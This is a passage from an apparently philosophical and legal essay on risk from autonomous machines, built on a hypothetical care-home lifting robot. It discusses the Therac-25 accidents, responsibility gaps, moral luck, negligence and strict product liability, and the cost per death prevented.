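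Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether an analysis's background theory is adequate, whether its model fits the case, and whether its calculations are correct. The robots' manufacturer might be wrong about how much pressure a frail heart can stand, omit the voltage surge from its fault tree, or confuse hours of operation with hours of lifting. Calculation errors can stay hidden for years. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists.

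Ord and colleagues point out that almost any other value is higher than an extremely low estimate, although they agree that in general a mistake could just as well make an estimate too high. If the robots' true rate were zero, the manufacturer would have overestimated the deaths by one a year, but if it were one in a million per hour, the manufacturer would have underestimated them by almost 10,000 a year.

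They also say that the adjustment matters mainly when the stakes are very high, and that an extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not be worth the trouble. A single patient's extra risk is about that size. But the manufacturer is deciding for 5 million patients, and across all of them the same doubt adds ten expected deaths a year.

The figure of eleven deaths assumes that nobody intervenes. If the robots really failed once in a million hours, they would kill about 27 people a day, and people would trace half of these deaths to the robots. If the manufacturer stopped the fleet after a week, about 190 people would have died. Since the chance that the analysis is wrong is one in 1,000, this raises the expected deaths from one to 1.2, and the robots are again much safer than lifting by hand. But the manufacturer would have to believe the first reports to stop the fleet that soon.

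### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with a beam of electrons or convert the electrons into X-rays, which required a beam about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent dangerous combinations of beam and equipment, but AECL relied largely on software in the Therac-25. Eleven went into use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses.

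In March 1983, AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. AECL explicitly left out any remaining programming errors, on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them, and seems to have considered only failures of the computer's hardware. Its quality assurance manager later said that the testing amounted to 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous errors had occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on their rate would have been about one per 900 hours.

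The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia. A woman told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that the woman had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads instead of the usual 200 or so.

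Seven weeks later, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose while the machine's display indicated that it had given no dose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the machine and told hospitals that the change had improved safety "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it told the Food and Drug Administration that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error.

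That figure affected how people interpreted the next injury. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the marks. AECL wrote that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later explained that the claimed improvement in safety had kept the staff from believing the machine could be at fault.

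In March 1986, a man in Tyler, Texas, felt what seemed like an electric shock during radiation treatment on a Therac-25. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, said the machine could not give an overdose and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave another patient an overdose. Both men died from their overdoses.

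The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the failure. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and had quickly corrected it. One part of the program could then keep the settings for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that he had to type faster. The earlier Therac-20 contained the same bug, but its independent hardware stopped the beam, so the only result was blown fuses.

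AECL mistakenly used a low probability of failure as evidence against reports that should have made it doubt that probability. To see how much a report should matter, suppose the manufacturer of the lifting robots starts with 5,000 robots, which work for 10 million hours in their first year. Its analysis puts their failure rate at one in ten billion per hour, but it thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the rate is actually one in a million. The chance of any death that year is one in 1,000 if the analysis is right, but a death is almost certain if the analysis is wrong. After one confirmed death, the manufacturer should therefore raise its probability that the analysis is wrong from 0.1% to about 50%.

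The Therac-25 was an unusually bad case because one person had written its software over several years with very little documentation. A modern manufacturer would probably do better. When AECL prepared a new safety analysis after the accidents, it assumed a rate of one in 10,000 per hour for every kind of software failure. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* objects that a single figure for such different failures is hard to justify. The new analysis still led AECL to add hardware that would protect patients even if the software failed, which did more for their safety than a better estimate could have.

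### Acting on uncertain probabilities

If a possible flaw in the analysis were always a reason for more precaution, nobody could ever sell a new machine. Someone could suggest that any product has a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden danger, and a second analysis to rule it out might also be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that independent analyses can reduce the doubt but never remove it. If two analyses each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But analysts who share textbooks and assumptions may make the same mistakes, as programmers do.

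*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and that people have to use them anyway when doing nothing is one of the options. For the care homes, doing nothing means that nurses continue to lift patients by hand, and ten patients a year die in falls. If a regulator kept the robots off the market until someone had proved a failure rate of one in ten billion, it would be accepting those deaths for the more than three thousand years that testing would take.

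The rate that matters for this decision is one in a billion per hour, above which robots are more dangerous than nurses. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observe that, because human surgeons often fail, a surgical robot that is only moderately dependable may still reduce the risk. Experience can show sooner whether a machine meets an easier standard. Suppose human drivers kill one person every 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse, which 10,000 cars could do in six months if each covered 60,000 miles a year. The corresponding figure for the lifting robots is 3 billion hours, which would take the whole fleet about four months and so still could not be completed before sale.

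A shorter test is still useful because it can expose the worst errors. If the robots' true failure rate were one in a million per hour, 1,000 robots working continuously for a year would have less than a one in 5,000 chance of having no failures. A year without failures would therefore nearly rule out the possibility that raised the expected number of deaths to eleven. It would be much weaker evidence against a rate of one in 10 million, at which the same robots would have a 42% chance of having no failures.

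The manufacturer could then expand the fleet in stages, each lasting only as many hours as the robots have already worked without a fatal failure. After n hours without one, the upper bound on the rate is 3/n, so even at that rate the next n hours would cause an average of three deaths. Each stage doubles the total hours worked, and it would take about ten stages to get from the test to a full year's use of the fleet. The limit on deaths would not hold if a fault struck every robot at once, or if a software update made the earlier record irrelevant. For those cases, the manufacturer would need precautions that work without a reliable estimate of the probability, such as a limiter that does not depend on the software.

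## Who answers for a failure nobody could foresee

Even a manufacturer that tests carefully and expands its fleet slowly will sometimes be surprised. When the care-home robot wrenched Tom's shoulders, nobody had imagined that an unusual request and a noisy lawnmower could make it pull too hard. Tom might want an explanation, an apology and payment for his treatment. These may come from different people, and the one who pays may not deserve any blame.

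### Control and knowledge

Porter lists four conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility. The person must be able to reason about what they do, have helped to cause the outcome, have had control over it, and have known enough about what they were doing. The control and knowledge requirements go back to Aristotle, and a competent adult who lacked either normally has an excuse. But ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better, so an engineer who never opened the test report is not excused by not knowing what was in it.

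Both requirements are hard to meet in the case of Tom's injury. The care worker had no time to stop the arm, and the engineers were not in the building. The engineers had controlled the arm's design months earlier, but they did not know what it would do in that room on that day.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, distinguish control over what a machine can do from control over how it does it. Engineers decide that a robot will lift people, but they may be unable to follow how a learned controller uses sensor readings to choose a particular grip. The usual approval process makes this worse, because a regulator examines one vehicle and assumes that the thousandth will behave the same way, but robots that adapt to their users come to behave differently from one another after delivery. If a robot hurts its user after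 months of adapting to him, investigators may struggle to tell whether the engineers designed the learning process badly or the robot learned the wrong thing from a good one. The people it learned from also influenced its behaviour, though it would be absurd to blame the user for expressing himself oddly.

### The case for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in the operating manual how the machine will react, and this transfers control to the operator. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

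A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it follows, so no manual can describe all its reactions. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. In another, a robot dog that has learned to gallop to save battery power runs into a child. Matthias argues that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, and that nobody has enough control over such behaviour. Since society is unlikely to give these machines up, it will face more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

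Whether the manufacturer is responsible depends largely on how specific its prediction has to be. It could not have predicted that the elevator would strand that executive on that morning. But Matthias says that a machine that learns by trial and error in use cannot avoid making errors, and a manufacturer that knows this can predict that there will be some. He also allows, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, which matters because people did control the decision to sell it.

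In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect their work. The officer ordered the attack but did not choose the victims. The machine chose them, but nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for wrongful deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

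Simpson and Müller reply that what matters is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. Sparrow's requirement would be even harder to defend in a care home. Lifting by hand causes ten fatal falls a year, and a careless nurse may be to blame for some of them. The robots cause one death, possibly with nobody to blame. Someone who preferred the ten deaths because people could be blamed for some of them would be putting blame ahead of patients' lives. A responsibility gap, if there is one, is a drawback of using the robots, but not a serious enough one to rule them out.

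### Tracing responsibility to an earlier decision

When a harm occurs, people often lack control over it because of something they decided earlier. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this idea in its simplest form to Sparrow's officer. It argues that he meets the control condition because he could choose whether to activate the weapon, and that people can therefore blame him for what it does next.

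The choice to activate a machine matters, but it only controls whether the machine acts. A care worker who presses the start button decides that the robot will lift a patient, not how hard it will pull. If pressing the button were enough to make her blameworthy, she would be to blame even if she had no reason to doubt the robot, just as she would if she had seen that its arm was loose. An account of blame needs to distinguish these cases.

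Porter distinguishes them by asking what people were doing when they handed a task to the machine. She compares these people to a drunk driver, who has little control when he hits a child but is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. On her account, using an autonomous system is a form of delegation. People who delegate start a task, have a substitute carry it out, and authorise the substitute to act for them. The consequences are then as attributable to them as if they had acted personally.

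In Tom's case, the people who delegate include the regulators who approved the robot, the engineers who set its limits and declared it ready, and David, the care home's manager, who puts the robots to work. A computer scientist whose discovery the engineers used is not among them, because she did not prepare the robot for this job.

Tom's injury is attributable to these people only in the sense that others can fairly ask them to justify their part in it. Whether they are to blame depends on their answers. Porter holds that people who delegate are to blame if they were negligent, if they ignored moral features of the risk such as who would bear it, or if their purpose did not justify imposing the risk.

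Porter illustrates this with the example of Jacinta, whose self-driving car takes her to the supermarket. Stripes of sunlight through the trees make the car slow to detect a child, and it injures him. If Jacinta had taken the car out only to enjoy a new toy, Porter would hold her partly to blame even if she had not been negligent. If she had used it to reduce pollution or because it was safer, she might escape blame.

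The lifting robots pass this test more easily than Jacinta's outing does. They prevent ten fatal falls for each death they cause, so a careful manufacturer that has also considered patients with brittle bones has a strong justification. A manufacturer whose robots only cut a care home's wage bill would have a weak one, and on Porter's account it would be to blame even for deaths that no amount of care could have prevented.

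Porter's account makes too much depend on motives, though. If the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, every child on the street is better off when she uses it, even for fun. It is hard to see why riding for fun should make her blameworthy for an accident that was less likely than one she might have caused by driving herself. It would be fairer to ask whether there were good enough reasons to use the car, even if she did not have them in mind.

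The comparison with drunk driving is also limited, because the driver did something wrong by getting into the car, while a careful manufacturer may have done nothing wrong at any stage. Porter accepts this, and writes that "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility". She therefore disagrees with Matthias less than she seems to. She identifies people who must answer questions about the decision to use the robot, and Matthias could accept that while denying that anyone is to blame for what the robot did.

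It helps here to separate several things that people may be missing when they complain of a gap. Santoni de Sio (2021) and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on rescue teams that work with swarms of robots, sets out in a table:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can legitimately blame for the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others why a decision came about |
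| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from public officials or institutions |
| Active responsibility | People aware, capable and motivated enough to prevent the harm |

If everyone acted well, Tom's injury leaves a culpability gap, which is not unfair. It may also leave a gap in moral accountability, because the engineers can explain why they released the robot but perhaps not why it pulled so hard. A gap in active responsibility would be more dangerous. If the care home and the engineers each assume that the other is watching the robot for strange behaviour, nobody protects the next resident.

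### When people foresee a failure but not its form

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that a lack of control does not have to create a responsibility gap. It describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but the chapter still holds him responsible because he knew that a seizure might cause an accident, weighed that risk and chose to drive.

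The chapter treats the owner of a self-driving car in the same way. The owner cannot know when or where the car will crash, but the kinds of accident it can have are limited. Anyone can foresee that a car might hit a cyclist, and an owner who didn't think of it should have. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap in responsibility if the consequences were unforeseeable.

On this view, Tom's injury does not leave a responsibility gap. Nobody foresaw the lawnmower's role, but anyone designing a lifting robot can foresee that it might pull too hard and hurt someone. If the robots' motors interfered with a kind of pacemaker invented five years after the robots went on sale, that would be a much better candidate for an unforeseeable harm.

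Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it, since anyone can foresee that a machine might cause some harm, but nobody can foresee every detail of an accident. A sensible test is whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the danger in enough detail to take a precaution against it. "The robot may pull too hard" is detailed enough, because a mechanical limiter would work whatever made the robot pull. "The robot may do something bad" is too vague to suggest much beyond a stop button and careful monitoring. A manufacturer that left out the limiter could not excuse itself by saying that it had not foreseen what would make the robot pull too hard.

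British judges have made a similar distinction. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a lamp burning a child was enough for liability, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals. Anyone could have foreseen a splash, but a minute or two later the cover reacted with the liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger and held that the employer was not liable. The distinction is narrow, since hot material burned the victim in both cases.

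Foreseeing a kind of accident is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Healthy drivers know that people sometimes lose consciousness at the wheel, but if a man with no history of illness has his first seizure while driving and hits a cyclist, few people would blame him. The driver with epilepsy seems different because his risk was much greater and he could perhaps have taken a bus. The chapter partly allows for this by defining a responsible person as a fitting candidate for punishment, who may not deserve it. But it seems wrong to call the healthy driver even a candidate.

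A patient or care worker who uses a lifting robot for an hour resembles the healthy driver, since a death is possible but extraordinarily unlikely. But a manufacturer that knows its fleet will kill about one patient a year cannot plead ignorance when that patient dies, so it has to offer a justification by showing that the robots were worth using despite the death.

The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap, if one existed, would not necessarily be a moral disaster. People punish wrongdoers partly to prevent further harm, but a programmer can sometimes prevent it by repairing the machine. They also punish wrongdoers to affirm the victim's worth, but a funeral can do that too. The argument about repair suits the lifting robots well, because one software update could protect 5 million patients. The argument about funerals is weaker, because the family of someone a robot killed may reasonably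 expect an acknowledgement from the company that built the robot, which a funeral does not provide.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think that people can, and sometimes should, take responsibility for harms that were not their fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child despite driving carefully. Friends will rightly tell the driver not to blame himself, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander did. Susan Wolf argues that a good person in this position accepts a closer connection to the harm than fault alone requires. The driver might visit the parents or offer to help them.

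Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) applied a related idea to autonomous weapons, proposing that an officer accept in advance that others may blame and punish him for whatever the weapons do. Maximilian Kiener (2022) objects and argues that people can instead take on a duty to answer for the harm, either before or after it happens. He thinks they can do this just by declaring it, much as they can give consent.

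Kiener's version is more convincing. If an officer has done nothing wrong, agreeing to be punished does not make him guilty, and punishing him would make him a scapegoat. But anyone can promise to investigate an accident, explain what they find and pay for the damage. The director of the robot company could promise this to Tom. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 makes this a little easier, because under it an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

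The idea's weakness is that it depends on someone being willing to take responsibility. A company that refuses may be behaving badly, but Tom would still have nobody to answer him. Porter's account has an advantage here, because the people who delegated to the robot owe an answer whether they volunteer or not.

### Three equally careful manufacturers

Suppose that three companies, Arden, Brook and Calder, each build a fleet of 5 million robots that lift patients, and all take equal care. Unknown to them, each fleet has a flaw that kills one patient a year on average, and half of these deaths are mistaken for natural ones. In the first year, Arden's robots kill nobody. One of Brook's robots visibly crushes a patient to death. One of Calder's robots causes a fatal heart attack that nobody connects to it.

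The companies' outcomes differed only by chance. Each company had a 37% chance of a year without deaths and a 37% chance of exactly one death, which was equally likely to be traced or untraced. If people judge Brook more harshly than Arden, they are judging it for something it did not control. Philosophers call this moral luck, and this case involves the kind Thomas Nagel described as luck in the way people's actions and projects turn out.

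The accounts of responsibility have different implications for the three companies:

| Account | Arden: no deaths | Brook: one traced death | Calder: one untraced death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No harm to answer for | Not responsible if it could not predict or control the failure | Same as Brook |
| Porter | No death to answer for, but the risk still needed a justification | Must answer for the death, and is to blame if its purpose did not justify the risk | Same as Brook, though nobody asks |
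| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | Took a risk that did no harm | Responsible if it could have foreseen this kind of accident | Same as Brook, though nobody knows |
| Taking responsibility | Can promise to answer for any future death | Can answer to the family | Can make a general promise, but cannot find the family |

None of these accounts excuses Calder on the grounds that its victim's death went unnoticed. An example in the Cambridge chapter explains why. A man steps in chewing gum dropped by someone who is long gone. That person is responsible for the gum, and the only difficulty is finding out who it was. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody is responsible even if all the facts are known. Calder's case resembles the gum example, except that people don't know there is anyone to look for.

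We can also treat the companies equally while accepting that Brook and Calder have more to answer for than Arden. Porter cites Michael Zimmerman's suggestion that bad luck makes people blameworthy for more things without making them more blameworthy. If all three companies were wrong to sell the robots, they are equally to blame for taking the risk, and Brook and Calder are also to blame for a death. If all three were right to sell them, none is to blame for anything.

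This is a good account of blame, but the lorry driver's case suggests that luck still affects what people ought to do after an accident. Brook's director ought to write to the dead patient's family, whereas Arden's director has no bereaved family to write to. It would be callous of Brook to answer the family by saying that it had been just as careful as Arden.

Arden has less reason to feel relieved than it may think. Neither company has any traced deaths, so Arden cannot tell whether its situation differs from Calder's. Suppose their engineers later discover the flaw and calculate that untraced deaths average half a death a year for each company. The chance that a company's robots caused at least one such death last year is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. Both companies should think it fairly likely that their robots killed someone, and both should repair their robots and publish what they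 have found, even though only one of them has killed anybody.

### Negligence

Courts still have to decide whether someone must pay. Under the law of negligence, the part of civil law closest to blame, a person has to pay for harm if they owed the victim a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows how negligence law treats an undiscoverable defect. In 1947, two men became paralysed after receiving spinal anaesthetics at an English hospital. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors did not generally know of this danger at the time, and in the Court of Appeal Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". The court held that the hospital had not been negligent,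 so the two men received no damages.

Judges have also had to decide when a foreseeable risk is small enough to ignore. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only a handful of times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. The second *Wagon Mound* case (1966) arose from a fire after a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. There the Privy Council explained that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only with a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. There was no good reason to spill the oil, so the shipowner's liability did not depend on the fire being likely. Together, the two decisions require people to compare a risk with the cost of avoiding it. That is closer to the view that every chance counts than to the de minimis principle, which *Bolton* alone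 seems to support.

If Arden, Brook and Calder all took reasonable care, none of them was negligent. The family of Brook's victim would then get nothing under negligence law, even if it was clear that a robot had killed him.

### Strict liability and undiscoverable defects

In 1985 the European Community adopted a directive that made producers pay for harm caused by defective products without the victim having to prove negligence. A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people generally have a right to expect. This liability is strict but not absolute, because the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

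The directive also gave producers a defence for undiscoverable defects, which lawyers call the development risk defence. A producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it supplied the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice explained that a producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge available, not the usual practice in its industry. That knowledge must also have been accessible. An adviser to the court gave the example of research by someone in Manchuria published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could hardly have been expected to find.

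Liability is less obvious when a producer knows that some of its products are defective but cannot tell which. An English court had to decide such a case in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products. Doctors already knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags.

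The judge, Michael Burton, held that the infected bags were defective because the public had a right to expect clean blood. The public, unlike doctors, did not know about the risk. He considered it irrelevant to this question that the authority could not have avoided supplying the bags. He also rejected the authority's defence. In his view, it covers only unknown risks, and once producers know that some of their products are defective, they supply them at their own risk, even if no test can find the defective ones.

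Other courts had already faced this problem. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply the defence to a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack, since manufacturers knew that bottles could crack in this way. In 1999 an Amsterdam court considered the case of a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion, a risk the blood service put at about one in a million. The court agreed that the blood was defective but allowed the defence, because no available test could have detected the virus in that donation.

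A cracked pin in a lifting robot is much like the bottle. The manufacturer knows that a few pins will crack, so under Burton's approach it would have to pay for a resulting death even if no inspection could have found the crack. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, it might not have to pay. Burton's approach suits a large fleet better. A manufacturer that knows the rate of a defect can predict roughly how many people it will harm and add the cost to the price, while the victim could not have prepared for the harm.

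A defect in a learned controller is harder to classify. If the defect is that learned controllers sometimes misjudge a grip, every manufacturer knows about it and the defence would never succeed. If it is that this controller fails when an unusual request coincides with a lawnmower, nobody knew about it and the defence might succeed almost every time. Burton's judgment does not settle which description to use, because everyone in that case agreed on what was wrong with the blood.

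Someone harmed by a learned controller may also have trouble showing that the robot was defective. A robot with a cracked pin is worse than others of its model, but one with a flawed controller is as its makers designed it. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), an English judge considering a broken hip implant rejected Burton's view that courts must always ignore whether a risk was avoidable, and thought a product's benefits could also be relevant. A manufacturer could use this reasoning to argue that its robots are as safe as anyone has a right to expect, because they are ten times safer than lifting by hand. If the argument succeeded, a family would receive compensation for a death caused by a cracked pin but not for one caused by the controller.

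### The new European rules

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so the 1985 directive will still apply to robots already in use in care homes. Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which is based on that earlier directive.

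The new directive expressly makes software a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to go on learning. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The European legislators therefore treat the decision to build an unpredictable machine as a reason for liability, whereas Matthias argued that manufacturers cannot fairly be liable for behaviour they cannot predict.

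Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes the product was defective if the company refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

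These changes would help the family of Brook's victim, because a robot that crushes the person it is lifting has obviously malfunctioned. They would do little for the family of Calder's victim, because disclosure could reveal the robot's record of the force it used only if the family already suspected the robot and could make a plausible case.

The development risk defence still exists, but it is narrower. A company has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product or while the product remained under its control. Control can include the ability to send software updates. The manufacturer therefore could not rely on what was known in 2027 if a flaw in the robots' controller was undiscoverable then but became discoverable in 2029, while it could still update the software. This means it has to keep looking for faults after the sale. It may also be liable for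 failing to supply an update that was necessary for safety.

Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets member states keep such rules. They may also introduce new exclusions for particular types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A manufacturer of lifting robots could therefore owe damages for an undiscoverable defect in one country but not in another.

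### Paying without being to blame

People clearly do sometimes owe something for a justified act. Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker was right to do it, but he still ought to pay for the furniture. This example counts against the view of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who, Porter notes, denied that people have a moral obligation to make up for harms they are not to blame for. It also weakens the objection that it is unfair to make a careful manufacturer pay when it has done nothing wrong.

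The manufacturer's position is similar if its robots are worth using. The robots save ten lives for each one they take, and the company earns money from every robot it sells. It would be unfair to leave the family of the one patient who died to bear the whole loss. The company can spread the cost of compensation over all 5 million patients, who benefit from the robots, at no more than $1.20 each a year. Having to pay also gives it a reason to look for safer designs, whether or not anyone could prove it had been careless.

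Punishment is different because it expresses condemnation. Porter and colleagues observe that a lack of moral fault tends to protect defendants in criminal cases, whereas civil liability can exist without fault. This division is sensible, because it would be wrong to imprison Brook's engineers for bad luck but not to make the company pay for the resulting harm.

Insurance can also remove most of the luck from the bill. If Arden, Brook and Calder each insure against traced deaths, they will all pay about 60 cents a year per robot, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, even though Brook has a bad year and Arden a good one.

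## What each view requires in a practical case

Insurance spreads the cost of the deaths that the lifting robots cause but does not prevent any of them. Suppose a supplier offers the manufacturer a part that would eliminate the fatal fault and create no new danger. The manufacturer has to decide whether to fit it to all 5 million robots.

### The price of preventing a death

Each robot lasts ten years, so without the part, the manufacturer can expect the fleet to kill ten people. At $12 a robot, the part would cost $60 million, or $6 million for each death it prevents. At $40 a robot, it would cost $200 million, or $20 million for each death. These figures assume a failure rate that nobody could confirm before sale.

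Suppose too that preventing a death is worth $10 million. Adler's example uses $6 million, and the US Department of Transportation recommended $9.4 million in 2015, as Goodall (2016) notes in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. He points out that such figures are for choosing between safety improvements, and that nobody may pay the sum and then kill someone. At $10 million a death, removing the fault is worth $100 million, or $20 a robot.

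The table gives each view's verdict if all patients face the same risk and share the cost of the part equally. It also includes a British legal standard that requires people to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate, assumed here to mean more than three times the benefit.

| View | Part at $12 a robot | Part at $40 a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore risks below one in a million a year | Not required | Not required |
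| Ignore abnormal failures | Required only if more than six of the ten deaths need no special explanation | Not required |
| Count every chance at its expected value | Required | Not required |
| Reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Required | Required |
| Justify the risk to each patient beforehand | Required | Not required |
| Justify the risk to the patients who die | Required | Required |

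Under the threshold, the manufacturer is excused from fitting the part at either price, because each patient's risk is one in 5 million a year. It would not be excused if the same limit applied to the risk over ten years. Smith would still allow the manufacturer to fit the part, while Monton would call that a mistake.

Someone who goes by expected value buys the part if it costs less than $20 a robot. At $40 they would think buying it was wrong, because the same $200 million could prevent 20 deaths if spent on measures that cost $10 million per death prevented. This argument is good when the buyer is a government that pays for both crash barriers and hospital wards, but it is weaker for a company, which will probably keep the money it saves.

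### How the robots kill and whom they endanger

The manufacturer can't apply Smith's rule about abnormal failures without knowing how the robots kill patients. It may leave out all ten deaths if patients can die only when a part breaks, but it must count deaths caused by the learned controller's ordinary errors. If those errors cause four of the ten deaths, the $12 part costs $15 million per counted death, so the rule doesn't require it, even though it would save ten people. The $40 part costs too much even if all ten deaths count.

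A manufacturer following this rule would spend less on a robot that killed people through broken parts than on one that killed just as many through ordinary errors, and patients have no reason to accept that difference.

Justifying the risk to each patient requires knowing how it is shared and who pays to reduce it. If every patient runs a one in 5 million risk, removing it is worth $2 a year to each. The $12 part costs each patient $1.20 a year, so nobody could reasonably object to paying for it. The $40 part costs each patient $4 a year, so patients judging their prospects beforehand could reasonably prefer to keep the money.

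The answer changes if half of the deaths fall on the 50,000 patients with brittle bones. Each faces a one in 100,000 risk, and removing it is worth $100 a year. Their complaint against leaving out the $40 part is much stronger than anyone else's complaint about paying $4. The manufacturer could also fit the part only to the robots that lift these patients. Even at the higher price, that would cost $2 million and prevent five deaths, or $400,000 per death prevented.

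Expected value also strongly supports this. It no longer supports buying the part for the other 4.95 million robots at either price, since even the $12 version would cost almost $11.9 million for each of the five remaining deaths. A manufacturer that looked only at the average risk would either buy 4.95 million parts that its own test doesn't justify or leave 50,000 people without a part that is obviously worth buying.

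Contractualists who compare complaints after the event would require the part for every robot at $12 or $40, because a patient who dies loses far more than anyone who pays. For the same reason, they would also have to require a part that cost $4,000 a robot. Each patient would pay $400 a year, still a much smaller loss than death, and the manufacturer would spend $2 billion for each death prevented. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason to give some weight to how unlikely each death was beforehand.

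### Leaving out the untraced deaths

Half of the ten deaths would be mistaken for natural ones. If the manufacturer doesn't count these, the part will seem to prevent only five deaths, and the cost per death prevented will seem twice as high.

| | All ten deaths | Only the five traced deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per death with the $12 part | $6 million | $12 million |
| Cost per death with the $40 part | $20 million | $40 million |
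| Required by expected value | The $12 part | Neither |
| Required unless grossly disproportionate | Both | The $12 part |

Expected value no longer supports the $12 part. The British standard no longer supports the $40 part but still requires the $12 part, because $12 million is well below three times the benefit. Nothing about the robots or their victims has changed, so a manufacturer that followed these new conclusions would be letting people die because of a gap in its records.

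An analyst can make this mistake even while believing that untraced deaths matter. An analyst who takes the number of deaths from accident reports will probably find about five in ten years and may never ask how many are missing. The analyst can correct the count by estimating the missing deaths from tests on dummies and from the robots' force records, then adding them to the total.

That some deaths may go uncounted is also a reason to use a standard that leans towards safety. With a factor of three, a company that counts only a third of the deaths will still buy any part that actually costs no more than $10 million per death prevented. Under a strict comparison of costs and benefits, any undercount can lead the company to reject a part that is worth buying.

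### As low as reasonably practicable

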